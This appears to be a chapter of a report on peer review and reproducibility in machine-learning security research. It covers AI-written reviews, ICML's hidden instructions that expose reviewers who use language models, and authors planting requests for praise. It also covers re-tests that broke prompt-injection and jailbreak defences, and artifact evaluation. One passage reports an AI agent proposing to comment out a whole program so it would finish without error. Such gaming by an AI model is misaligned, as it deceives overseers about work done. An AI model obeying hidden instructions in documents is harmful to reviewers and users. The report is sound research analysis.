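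Authors also use AI models to write papers. By Emi's count, 9% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 were more than half AI-written, and papers with more AI text received lower scores on average. Some submissions cited works that do not exist.

### How the conferences responded

ICLR already allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. After the complaints, ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use without completing their review (desk rejection). It treats invented references as a breach of its code of ethics. If reviewers post false claims or invented references, ICLR can reject their own papers.

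ICLR uses detection software only to decide which papers and reviews deserve a closer look. Before ICLR rejects a flagged paper, a senior committee member must find concrete evidence, such as a made-up reference. This protects authors from the software's mistakes but adds work for people already short of time.

ICML went further in 2026 and forbade some of its reviewers to use language models at all. According to Library Learning Space (2026), the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out. Human readers would not see them, but a language model writing the review would follow them and leave telltale signs in its text. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that the conference caught 398 reviewers who had broken the rules. ICML deleted all of a reviewer's reviews if more than half turned out to be AI-written, according to *AI's latest casualty*,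 a post on the forum LessWrong.

The method can catch only reviewers who gave the file to a model and missed the signs in its answer, so 398 is a minimum. It cannot be compared with Pangram's 21%, which is a share of reviews at a conference with different rules.

Authors can exploit the same weakness by hiding a request for a favourable review in their own paper. The request would not affect a reviewer who worked without a model, but one who relied on a model might pass on the resulting praise. Heye and colleagues list manipulated papers among the problems that researchers must solve before conferences can use AI reviewing tools widely.

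ICML could punish the reviewers because most of them were also authors. For each paper they submit, authors must nominate a qualified person to review other submissions, and anyone with four or more papers must help with the reviewing or organising. If a reviewer neglects the job, ICML may reject all of that reviewer's own papers. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also allows the organisers to give the names of people who broke the rules to other conferences and journals that ask for them.

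In March 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because each had an author who had let a chatbot review somebody else's work. The threat of rejection gives reviewers a strong reason to do the work themselves, but the rejections did not depend on whether the papers were sound. A correct paper on a serious flaw in an AI system could have been among them.

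## Testing published defences again

Peer reviewers seldom run a defence's code, so the first determined attack on it often comes after publication. Other researchers attack the published defence within the limits its authors set and report how much of the claimed protection is left. Three large re-tests, in 2018, 2020 and 2025, covered 34 defences in total, and the researchers got past 32 of them at least in part.

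### Why robust accuracy can only fall

When testers run several attacks, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose a model classifies all 1,000 test images correctly without an attack. One attack makes it misclassify 300 of them. A second makes it misclassify 250, including 150 of those 300. Together, the attacks cause errors on 400 images, so the model's measured robust accuracy is 60%.

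In symbols, let *c*(*x*, *a*) be 1 if the model still classifies image *x* correctly after attack *a*, and 0 if it does not. Then

measured robust accuracy = average over *x* of [ minimum over *a* of *c*(*x*, *a*) ]

A third attack adds one more value to each minimum. This can change a minimum from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1, so the measured figure either falls or stays the same. The measured figure is therefore only an upper bound on the true one.

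In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend taking the minimum across attacks for each image, as above. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which would be 70% in the example, makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

Authors can also get a good score for a weak defence by testing it with weak attacks, often without realising they are doing so. Adaptive attacks are meant to prevent this. Athalye and colleagues require testers to design these attacks after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of how it works and no limits except those in the threat model. If the defence later changes, testers have to design a new attack.

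In tests of recent language models, more effort by the attacker produced more successful attacks. In the benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries*, one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios and can change its approach after each reply. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time when only the first try counted, and 8.3 to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

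A comparison between two products can also mislead if the number of attempts differs. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. Attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. With a single attempt, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1%, which would look close to Opus 5's 2.0% if the number of attempts were left out.

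### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, all claimed to protect a model from an attacker with full access to it. Most attacks on such models use the gradient, a calculation of how each small change to the input would affect the output. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless or misleading, so standard attacks failed even though altered images that would fool the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues found other ways to reach those images, breaking six of the seven defences completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly. With Defense-GAN, the model still classified 55% of the attacked images correctly.

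Some of the original authors had considered stronger attacks and dismissed them. Xie and colleagues, who proposed resizing and padding each image at random, wrote that one such attack would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Another defence, by Buckman and colleagues, combined thermometer encoding, a new way of encoding images, with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples. They reported a robust accuracy of 80%, but under the new attack it was 30%. The defence was therefore less robust than adversarial training alone, since a model by Madry and colleagues that was trained this way without the encoding kept 47%.

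The two defences that held, one by Madry and colleagues and the other by Na and colleagues, were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that either group had claimed. Both groups had tested their own work with strong attacks, and as a result they claimed lower accuracy. Na and colleagues claimed only 16%, and for a smaller permitted change to each pixel. In early 2018, these two papers were among the soundest of the nine but ranked near the bottom by headline figures.

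### Thirteen defences whose authors had tried harder

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no researchers who proposed defences tested them with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and got past all of them.

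The retests needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Many authors had tested their own defence with an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier one, without redesigning it for the new target. Most of the thirteen defences gave no measurably better protection than an ordinary comparison model.

Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams that had published the thirteen defences and offered them the attack code or the altered images so that they could check the results. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply. This is unusually good confirmation, because the people with the most to lose from the result had the means to dispute it.

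Tramèr and colleagues set out to test whether the original evaluations of these defences were adequate. They say some of the ideas behind the defences could still make a model more robust.

### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers largely went back to weak tests for language model defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, consider the evaluation of these defences worse than that of image defences ten years earlier. Many researchers test a defence on a fixed list of jailbreaks or prompt injections that worked on an earlier model when first published. Others run a general-purpose attack with little computing power, without adapting it to the defence.

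Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences. Some add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter inputs or outputs, and some set a hidden trap for the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the new tests, the success rate exceeded 90% against most of the twelve. The lowest was 71%, against a filter called PIGuard.

The table gives some results from the 2018 and 2025 re-tests. Lower robust accuracy and higher attack success both indicate a weaker defence.

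| Defence | Re-test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | Robust accuracy | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | Robust accuracy | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | Robust accuracy | 32.8% | 0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2025 | Attack success | 2% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | 2025 | Attack success | about 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 2025 | Attack success | about 1% | over 95% |

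(Nasr and colleagues measured the "before" figures for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching themselves, using a standard set of fixed attacks.)

The results for MELON, one of the defences that set a trap, show how much an attack can achieve through repeated attempts and how much it gains from knowledge of the defence. An automatic attack that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time by trying many variations. When it used full knowledge of the paper and the code, it succeeded 95% of the time.

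People did even better than the automatic attacks, so a defence that survives every automatic attack may still fail against a person. More than 500 people took part in an online contest to defeat some of the defences. Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with an automatic attack on a subset of the tasks. The automatic attack succeeded in 69% of cases, and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

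Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand, because an automatic judge can be fooled. They followed each original paper's test procedure where they could, so the twelve figures do not show which defence is best. PIGuard's 71% and MetaSecAlign's 96%, for example, come from different tests.

### How far to trust a re-test

The re-testers chose which defences to test, which limits what their results show about defences in general. This is least of a concern for the 2018 selection, because Athalye and colleagues took every ICLR paper of a certain kind, except two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only to resist attackers who cannot see inside the model. Seven in nine is therefore a fair description of that kind of paper at that conference. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, taking only one when several shared the same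 idea. They say they reported every defence they initially selected, whatever the outcome. Nasr and colleagues also chose for variety.

These results don't show what share of all published defences would fail. Researchers have little reason to publish a failed attempt to break a defence, so the published record may overstate how often defences fail. It may also understate this, because academics usually don't regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, according to the research on automated attacks described below. This is why these papers cover nine or thirteen defences at once. A weak defence that nobody finds interesting may never be re-tested.

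Re-testers also make mistakes. Athalye and colleagues had reported reducing a defence called Stochastic Activation Pruning to 0% accuracy. Its authors had not released their complete code by then, so the re-testers used their own version. Two years later, Carlini and one of the defence's authors published *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The re-testers' version contained a flaw that weakened the defence, and their attack did not work on the correct one. A new attack reduced the correct version's accuracy to 0.1%. A robust accuracy figure can therefore rise if an earlier attack proves invalid, though this one barely changed.

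A re-test also doesn't show how much effort a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how many resources that would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. A company mainly worried about casual misuse by customers could reasonably install a filter that a determined expert would defeat.

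A small group of people does much of this work, and Carlini co-wrote all three re-tests. The USENIX Security programme lists staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the 2025 team, Nasr and colleagues. These companies compete with the makers of some of the defences. But the twelve defences included Google's own filter, Model Armor, and attacks on it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Commercial rivalry is also less of a concern when a paper reports a break than when it reports a defence, because anyone with the attack and the target can repeat the break.

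### Sabre

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), a paper accepted for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, proposed a defence meant to remove an attacker's changes from an image before the model classifies it. Diallo and Patras tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, among other data. Carlini's blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) explains why one of the results is impossible, a flaw readers could have found with pencil and paper.

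Each pixel in an MNIST image has a brightness *x* between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Diallo and Patras gave a result for an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5. But no pixel is further than that from medium grey:

|*x* − 0.5| ≤ 0.5 for every *x* from 0 to 1

The attacker can therefore turn every image in the collection into the same grey square without breaking the rules. The model now receives an identical input whether the original was a 3 or an 8. If it always answers "3", it is right only for the 3s, about a tenth of the images. Guessing does not help either. If the model answers each digit *d* with probability *q*(*d*), and each digit makes up a tenth of the images, its expected accuracy is

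0.1 × *q*(0) + 0.1 × *q*(1) + … + 0.1 × *q*(9) = 0.1

because the ten probabilities add up to 1. (The digits in MNIST are not perfectly balanced, so always answering with the most common one does slightly better than 10%.) This is one permitted attack, and robust accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under any permitted attack. No model of any design can do better than about 10%.

According to Carlini's post, a graph in the Sabre paper shows an accuracy of over 60% at this point. In a separate technical paper he gives 92.66%, which he had the language model GPT-4 read off a graph. Both numbers are far above the limit, so the evaluation had to contain a mistake.

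Carlini found another warning sign in one row of the paper's results, where the model was 83% accurate without an attack and 94% accurate under attack. Diallo and Patras replied that their defence improves accuracy by removing noise from the images. Carlini answered that, in that case, an "attack" that left the images unchanged would be more effective than the ones they had used, so those must have been very weak.

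The reviewers could have noticed both problems without running any code. Carlini needed the authors' released code to find the cause, which was a bug in the evaluation. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

Diallo and Patras responded that their first release had been incomplete, and published a second version of the code. It included a component that their paper does not describe. They said they had left it out of the paper for lack of space and because it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the defence needed the component, the paper should have described it, and if it did not, the defence had already failed. He also found a bug in the second version, and broke that version by changing one line.

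The authors told Carlini that this version also needed an adjustment, at least for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. He emailed them six times in six weeks asking for the code or a description, but received neither. He then asked the conference's programme chairs for help and exchanged several messages with them, but learned nothing new. He made his criticism public on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. An online listing of the conference's talks includes Sabre on the second day.

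Carlini received a third version in late May. It changed about 300 lines of code, again without any explanation in the paper, and he broke it by disabling one line. A fourth version followed on 4 June, and he last revised *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* on 1 July. There is no known erratum or retraction of the Sabre paper. The version in the conference proceedings describes a defence that its authors have since changed three times.

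Most of this account comes from Carlini, who was clearly exasperated by the end. Releasing buggy code is forgivable, as he says himself, and mistakes are much harder to find when authors release no code. But any reader can check the argument about the grey square, so his central objection does not depend on who behaved well in the correspondence.

A paper accepted at the previous year's conference made the even stranger claim that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing each pixel by up to 1 is already enough to turn any image into any other. Carlini, who says he has broken more than 30 published defences, is surprised that so few others try. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who beats him to breaking the next such defence published at a leading security conference.

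### AI agents as re-testers

Software might do some of this work if few people want to. Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can carry out such attacks. AI agents receive the description and code of an image defence and must produce altered images that fool it. A program scores them by counting how many of the altered images the defended model gets wrong, so no human or AI judge is needed.

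The benchmark described in a preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) has two groups of defences. The first contains 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, whose creators rewrote published defences to make them short and easy to analyse. The second contains 51 real implementations from researchers' own code. To find them, the team started with 612,495 arXiv papers and narrowed them to 211 distinct defences with public code. They could get the code for only 46 papers to run within a few hours, mainly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

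The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Testing only on the exercises would also have missed most of the improvement between two Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but on the real defences Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% and Opus 4 broke 30%.

The 37% is not the share of image defences that are broken. The agents may have failed on the other 63% because they struggled with messy code, so those defences have not passed a useful re-test. The team warns in the preprint that it sometimes used simplified versions or poor settings, so breaking one implementation is not conclusive evidence against the defence itself. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, and a model might have seen those attacks in training. The team doubted that this mattered much, because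 giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly improved its results.

These figures are now old. No AutoAdvExBench results are known for models released in 2026. The project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7, not even Opus 4, so it is probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had AI agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 write and improve attack programs, starting from more than 30 published methods. The agents' best program succeeded in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier automatic method succeeded 82% of the time. The agents had developed the program using only other models. The program requires full access to the target model's inner workings, which outsiders have only for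 models that anyone can download.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the collection of earlier methods. That may be enough for re-testing, since Tramèr and colleagues had also beaten thirteen defences with known tools. The *Claudini* researchers propose requiring every new defence to survive at least an automated search of this kind. Authors could run one before they submit a paper, though a search that fails to break the defence would not prove that it is sound.

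Some recent results favour the defenders. In *AgentDyn* (2026), researchers wrote their own adaptive prompt injections for three commercial models. The attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-5-mini, 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers conclude that attack development now lags behind defence development. This is plausible for the latest commercial models, which resisted several older attacks almost completely. But weak attacks would also produce low success rates, and the researchers describe finding strong ones as an open problem.

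Papers continue to report perfect scores for new defences. *APEX* (October 2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, reports an attack success rate of 0% on two benchmarks under its authors' own adaptive attacks. The authors also tried an automatic attack called AutoDojo on a third benchmark, but left it out of their adaptive results because it did little better than the original attacks. They acknowledge that a proper test on that benchmark would need stronger attacks. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also had attack success rates near zero when first reported.

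## Code, data and appendices: what papers release and whether it works

Carlini could trace Sabre's impossible result to a single line because its code was public. Code is often unavailable, though. Olszewski and colleagues looked for the code behind ten years of security papers that used machine learning. They found it for only 40% of the papers, and more than half of that code would not run.

Researchers call the code, data, models and instructions behind a paper's results its artifact. Many security conferences now have a committee that examines the artifacts of accepted papers, a process known as artifact evaluation. Two smaller conferences, ACSAC and ACM WiSec, introduced it to security research in 2017, and the USENIX Security Symposium followed in 2020.

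### Three badges

A committee can award an artifact up to three badges. "Artifacts Available" means outsiders can get the artifact from a site that will keep it permanently. "Artifacts Functional" means committee members ran it and found it documented, complete and consistent with the paper. "Results Reproduced" means they used it to obtain the paper's main results.

An artifact can earn the first badge without anyone running the code. USENIX Security requires a permanent reference, such as a DOI, according to *Badges*, a page on secartifacts, a website where security conferences post their artifact rules. GitHub links no longer count because owners can change or delete what they keep there.

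Under USENIX's rules for its 2026 symposium, at least two committee members examined each artifact. The second and third badges were optional, and evaluators could write to authors anonymously if something failed to install. At NDSS, evaluators first check that the artifact starts. secartifacts' *Call for Artifacts* advises NDSS authors to follow their own instructions on a fresh setup before submitting. NDSS does not accept proofs written on paper, because evaluators lack the time and often the expertise to check them.

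Of the 114 artifacts NDSS evaluated in 2026, 112 earned the first badge, 97 the second and 70 the third, according to secartifacts' *Results*. secartifacts' *Results* for that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) show 56, 46 and 37. The 44 NDSS papers without the third badge did not necessarily fail to reproduce, since authors choose which badges to apply for and some may not have asked for that one.

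### What the four conferences require

The leading security conferences have different rules on releasing artifacts.

| Conference | Must authors share their artifacts? | When? | Must a committee run them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Yes, or explain why they cannot | Three days after the paper is due | No |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Yes, where legal, ethical and practical | About three days after the paper is due | No such rule known |
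| IEEE S&P 2027 | No, but "strongly encouraged" | After acceptance | No |
| NDSS 2026 | No | After acceptance | No |

USENIX requires every submission to include an "Open Science" appendix, which describes the artifacts and how to get them, or explains why the authors cannot provide them. Three days after the paper deadline, the artifacts are frozen and authors may no longer change them. If the conference accepts the paper, the authors must publish everything that can safely and legally be public, or they lose their place. In 2026, the reviewers also had to agree with any excuse for not sharing. (Some authors withhold material because it could help attackers, which "Withholding dangerous details while supporting the claim" takes up.)

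This gives reviewers access to the code while they are deciding on the paper, although they don't have to run it. The freeze also makes clear which version they saw. Sabre, by contrast, kept releasing new versions of its code after the conference had accepted the paper.

The *Call for Papers* from SIGSAC, the professional group behind ACM CCS, requires a similar appendix, in which authors list every artifact needed to evaluate the paper's main contributions. A year earlier, ACM CCS's *Call for Artifacts* only encouraged authors with accepted papers to take part in artifact evaluation.

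IEEE S&P and NDSS let authors decide whether to submit their artifacts for evaluation. NDSS papers that pass the evaluation carry their badges on the first page and include a two-page appendix about the artifact.

USENIX's 2027 symposium also no longer accepts papers in a separate "Replication" category, which could discourage checking. Researchers who repeat someone else's study may now have to persuade reviewers that the work is novel. Security reviewers interviewed by Soneji and colleagues mentioned novelty more than any other criterion.

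### From 744 papers to 59

Olszewski and colleagues collected every paper they could find from these four conferences between 2013 and 2022 that trained a machine-learning model and reported its performance, 744 in total. They looked for each paper's code in the paper itself, on search engines and on the authors' websites, then tried to run what they found. The project took more than eight person-years and 10,000 hours of computing.

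| | Papers | Share of all papers | Share of papers with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used machine learning | 744 | 100% | |
| Released code | 298 | 40% | 100% |
| Released code that ran | about 130 | 18% | 44% |
| Gave results within 5% of those claimed | 59 | 8% | 20% |

Most of the papers outside the 8% released no code, so nobody could test them this way. The 8% is therefore not the share of papers with correct results. Of the programs that ran, 66 lacked settings, files or usable output, and only 11 gave results that differed from the paper. Olszewski and colleagues could compare results for 70 programs, and 59 of those (84%) matched. The published counts for the four conferences add up to 302 programs instead of 298, so these figures may be off by one or two.

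Olszewski and colleagues spent at most an hour setting up and repairing each program. If it still did not run, they recorded it as not working, though its authors or an outsider with a week to spare might have fixed it. They stopped training any model after ten hours, although some needed months, so a few of the mismatches may come from unfinished training. When two team members got different results, the team counted the better one.

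The age of the code also matters. A program from 2014 may have run perfectly when it was released and failed years later because the software it depended on had changed. The study measures whether someone unfamiliar with the code can get it working in an hour, some time after publication, which is useful to know when deciding whether to check a claim.

*On the Reproducibility of Provenance-based Intrusion Detection that uses Deep Learning* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce eight systems that detect intruders from records of a computer's activity. The attempt ran into incomplete code, unavailable data and inconsistent descriptions of the experiments. More time would not have solved all of these problems, because debugging cannot recover a dataset that was never released.

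### Why the code failed

The most common problem was with the outside software packages that the code relied on. These packages change over time, and authors often did not record which versions they had used. Some code from as late as 2022 needed a version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that the usual tools could no longer install.

Other repositories were missing files or instructions. In 13% of them, the file that should explain how to use the code contained only a title. One had more than 70 files and no instructions, and its authors had disabled every line of the main program. Another required a $1,000 oscilloscope to collect data that its authors had not shared.

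Some code was never meant to reproduce a paper's results, and might demonstrate the system on one example without calculating the reported accuracy. One program, from a paper that claimed a performance improvement, printed only "DONE!". But Olszewski and colleagues reproduced the results of a paper on cookie notices in under ten minutes, because it came with trained models and thorough instructions.

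Of the 744 papers, 267 did not describe their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model, such as its number of layers. About 36% (269 papers) relied on data that their authors had collected but not released, and 243 of those papers did not explain why.

### Did the committees help?

Olszewski and colleagues also tested whether authors released code more often after artifact committees began. They compared the share of papers with code before 2020 with the share from 2020 to 2022, then shuffled the data between the two periods 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a bigger difference than the real one. It did so in 6.8% of the shuffles (p = 0.068). They concluded that the committees had "yet to achieve their intended goals".

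The test is weak evidence that code sharing increased, and it does not support the conclusion that sharing stayed the same. A p-value of 0.068 means that if sharing had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would still turn up about once in 15 tries. The study had only three years of data after the change, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

If the test shuffled the ten yearly shares, as its description suggests, it could hardly have succeeded. There are 120 ways to choose three years out of ten, so the lowest possible p-value was

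1/120 ≈ 0.008

Olszewski and colleagues use a p-value of 0.005 as the threshold for significance. The test could not have met that threshold no matter how much the committees had helped.

The comparison also combines four conferences, of which only USENIX Security had a committee in those three years, so the other three would dilute any effect there. Even if the p-value had been tiny, the committees might not have been the cause, because sharing code could have become more common anyway.

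Released code does not always run. At USENIX Security, artifacts reviewed by the artifact evaluation committee ran more often than those that were not, though there were too few to test the difference properly. Olszewski and colleagues also followed the instructions for 19 artifacts from 2022 and agreed with the committee's badges for 15 of them. Most of the disagreements came from outdated packages or from files that only the committee could access.

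### The 2025 follow-up

Two years later, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, made a better comparison. It examined 2,009 papers from all areas of security, published at four smaller conferences between 2013 and 2023. ACSAC and WiSec had run committees since 2017, while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P had none.

They found artifacts for 579 papers (29%) and could run 35% of those they tried. Another 11% needed special hardware or a licence. Only 78 papers (3.9%) had code that ran and was designed to reproduce the paper's results. This figure is not comparable with the 8% in the first study, which covered only machine-learning papers and counted results that matched.

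Between 2013 and 2023, the share of the papers that included code rose from 3% to half, and the share with code that ran rose from under 1% to 21%.

At ACSAC, artifacts that the committee had reviewed were more likely to run than those it had not, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 54 percentage points for the difference. At WiSec, the interval was −18 to 27 points. The WiSec data are too limited to show whether the committee helped a good deal, made no difference or coincided with worse code.

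Olszewski and colleagues suggest that the two committees' procedures may explain the contrast. ACSAC's evaluators spent a month going back and forth with authors, who could fix problems as they came up, while WiSec's evaluators tried each artifact and told the authors the result. This is plausible, but authors with good code may also be more willing to submit it. In that case, the artifacts submitted to ACSAC would have run more often even without the committee's help.

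### Badges a few years later

A badge records what evaluators found at the time. In the follow-up, 24% of the artifacts with a "Results Reproduced" badge did not run, mostly because they needed unreleased data or extra equipment. One artifact with an "Available" badge linked to an empty repository. Badges can also understate what an artifact does. Two papers had only the "Functional" badge although their code reproduced the published results, perhaps because the authors had never applied for the higher badge.

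Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tried to use 97 artifacts that had earned the highest badge. These came from ACSAC and PETS, a privacy conference, with one set from 2020 and one from about five years later. About 12 had disappeared or lacked key parts. Of the remaining 85, 27% needed resources that may be hard to get, and 22% did not run within an hour. That left 43, or 44% of the original 97.

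All 97 artifacts had once worked for independent evaluators, who could ask the authors for help, but someone who finds the paper later usually has only the instructions. The 44% figure also excludes artifacts that might run for someone with the right equipment.

*Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research*, a separate position paper by Mirkovic and Balenson (2026), argues that artifact evaluation has improved the availability and quality of code but has not led researchers to build on each other's work. It proposes "living artifacts" that would run on public research computers, where other teams could extend them. Mirkovic and Olszewski may get a chance to influence practice, since IEEE S&P has named both among its artifact evaluation chairs for 2027.

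### Language models as evaluators

Setting up other people's code is slow, repetitive work, and committees depend on volunteers to do it. Heye and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of it, using papers whose code Olszewski's team had already tried by hand. One model read the paper and its instructions and predicted whether the code would run. An AI agent then tried to install and run the code in an isolated environment.

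The combined system agreed with the human result on 72.2% of 126 papers. Always answering "does not run" would have scored slightly higher, because 73.8% of the papers had code that did not run. The system correctly identified 9 of the 33 papers whose code ran, and wrongly passed 11 whose code did not.

The first stage was supposed to save time by screening out papers whose code could not be made to run, but it rejected only six of 130, and three of those had code that ran. The agent was more useful. On its own, it set up about 28% of the programs that humans had been able to run, and when it failed, it logged what had gone wrong.

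Heye and colleagues used two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o mini, both well behind the best models of 2026. A current agent would probably do much better, but it would still need supervision, because an agent told to make a program run may do so in a way that defeats the purpose. In one early experiment, the agent proposed turning the entire program into comments, which computers ignore, so the program would have finished without an error but done nothing.

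Artifacts also pose some risk to whoever runs them, human or AI. The 2025 follow-up found one that switched off a security feature of the computer's memory and never switched it back on, which its instructions did not mention. The authors did not reply to two emails.

### Nine pitfalls in language-model papers

Even if a paper's code runs, readers also need to know which model it ran on to check the results. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers for failure to identify the model and eight other pitfalls, and found at least one of the nine in every paper. Two members of their 15-person team read each paper separately, then settled their differences.

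The table counts papers in which a pitfall was fully, partly or probably present, and those whose authors discussed it.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected | Discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the model precisely | 62 | 0 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test cases in training | 47 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The authors extend their conclusions to untested models | 34 | 5 |
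| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model gets only part of it | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | One prompt serves every model, or suits the task badly | 23 | 5 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on clues unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
| Data poisoning | Nobody checked web data for planted material | at least 20 | 0 |
| Inaccurate labels | A language model labels the data and nobody checks it | 15 | 9 |
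| Model collapse | Training on other models' output may degrade the model | at least 10 | 0 |

For model ambiguity, the 62 papers include the 53 (73.6%) that failed to identify the model throughout and nine that did so in part.

Not every entry in the table is an error that changed a result. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid, since companies rarely disclose their training data. For data leakage, 27 of the 47 papers are only "likely" cases, usually because the test data was online before the model's training ended. Evertz and colleagues checked one such dataset of software flaws. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes, and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, so the models had apparently not memorised the data.

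Context truncation probably did more damage. Of 15 papers on using models to detect software flaws, eight used at least one model that could take in no more than 512 tokens. In three standard datasets, about half of the flawed functions were longer than that, and a model could not find a flaw in the part that was cut off.

The reviewers' agreement in their judgements averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The finding on model ambiguity depends less on judgement than most of the others, because it is fairly easy to check whether a paper names an exact model version.

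### Two snapshots under one name

The success rates given earlier for two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots, 4.63% and 16.11%, come from a test by Evertz and colleagues. They gave each model a secret to keep and tried 16 kinds of attack to extract it.

Chance could produce some difference even between two runs on the same snapshot. If both snapshots had the same true success rate *p*, the typical size of the gap between two sets of *n* attempts (its standard error) would be

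√( 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The average of the two measured rates is 10.37%. With *n* = 1,000, the formula gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The measured gap was 11.5 points, more than eight times as large. Chance produces a gap of at least two standard errors about once in 20 tries, and practically never produces a gap of eight. The formula assumes that the attempts were independent, which is not quite true when many of them use the same kind of attack, but the gap is far too large for this to matter.

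By contrast, the attacks succeeded 0.10% of the time on GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot and 0.20% on its November snapshot. The rate doubled, but only from one success in 1,000 attempts to two. Three successes cannot be split more evenly between two snapshots, so the result is no evidence that the snapshots differ.

The May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o had ten successes, a rate of 1.01%, while the August snapshot had one. If 11 successes were divided at random between the two snapshots, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.2% of the time. OpenAI probably made the model harder to attack between May and August, but a reader couldn't learn that from the name "GPT-4o".

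Model snapshots matter for defensive tools too. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a system for detecting hateful posts. The original paper had identified the model only as GPT-4. The rebuilt system caught 82% of hateful posts with one version of GPT-4 and 41% with another. The second version had a higher threshold for labeling a post hateful, so it also raised fewer false alarms. Someone who rebuilt the system with the wrong version might conclude that the original results were exaggerated.

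### When the provider changes the model

Evertz and colleagues note that companies often update a model to make it more reliable or harder to attack, but keep the same name. A jailbreak that fails in June may therefore have worked in March. The company may have fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

Naming the exact snapshot solves this problem only while the company still offers that snapshot. After that, other researchers can only try the attack on a newer model, and a different success rate could come from the model, the attack or both. The only evidence about the original experiment is then what the original researchers saved.

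Conference schedules make this more likely. Papers for the first round of USENIX Security 2027 were due by 25 August 2026, almost a year before the symposium, though the conference publishes papers from that round early in 2027 unless the authors ask for a delay.

If evaluators ran the attack while the snapshot was still available, a "Results Reproduced" badge remains independent evidence that the attack worked, even after the snapshot is gone. But the badge covers only what they tested, and later readers cannot repeat the check.

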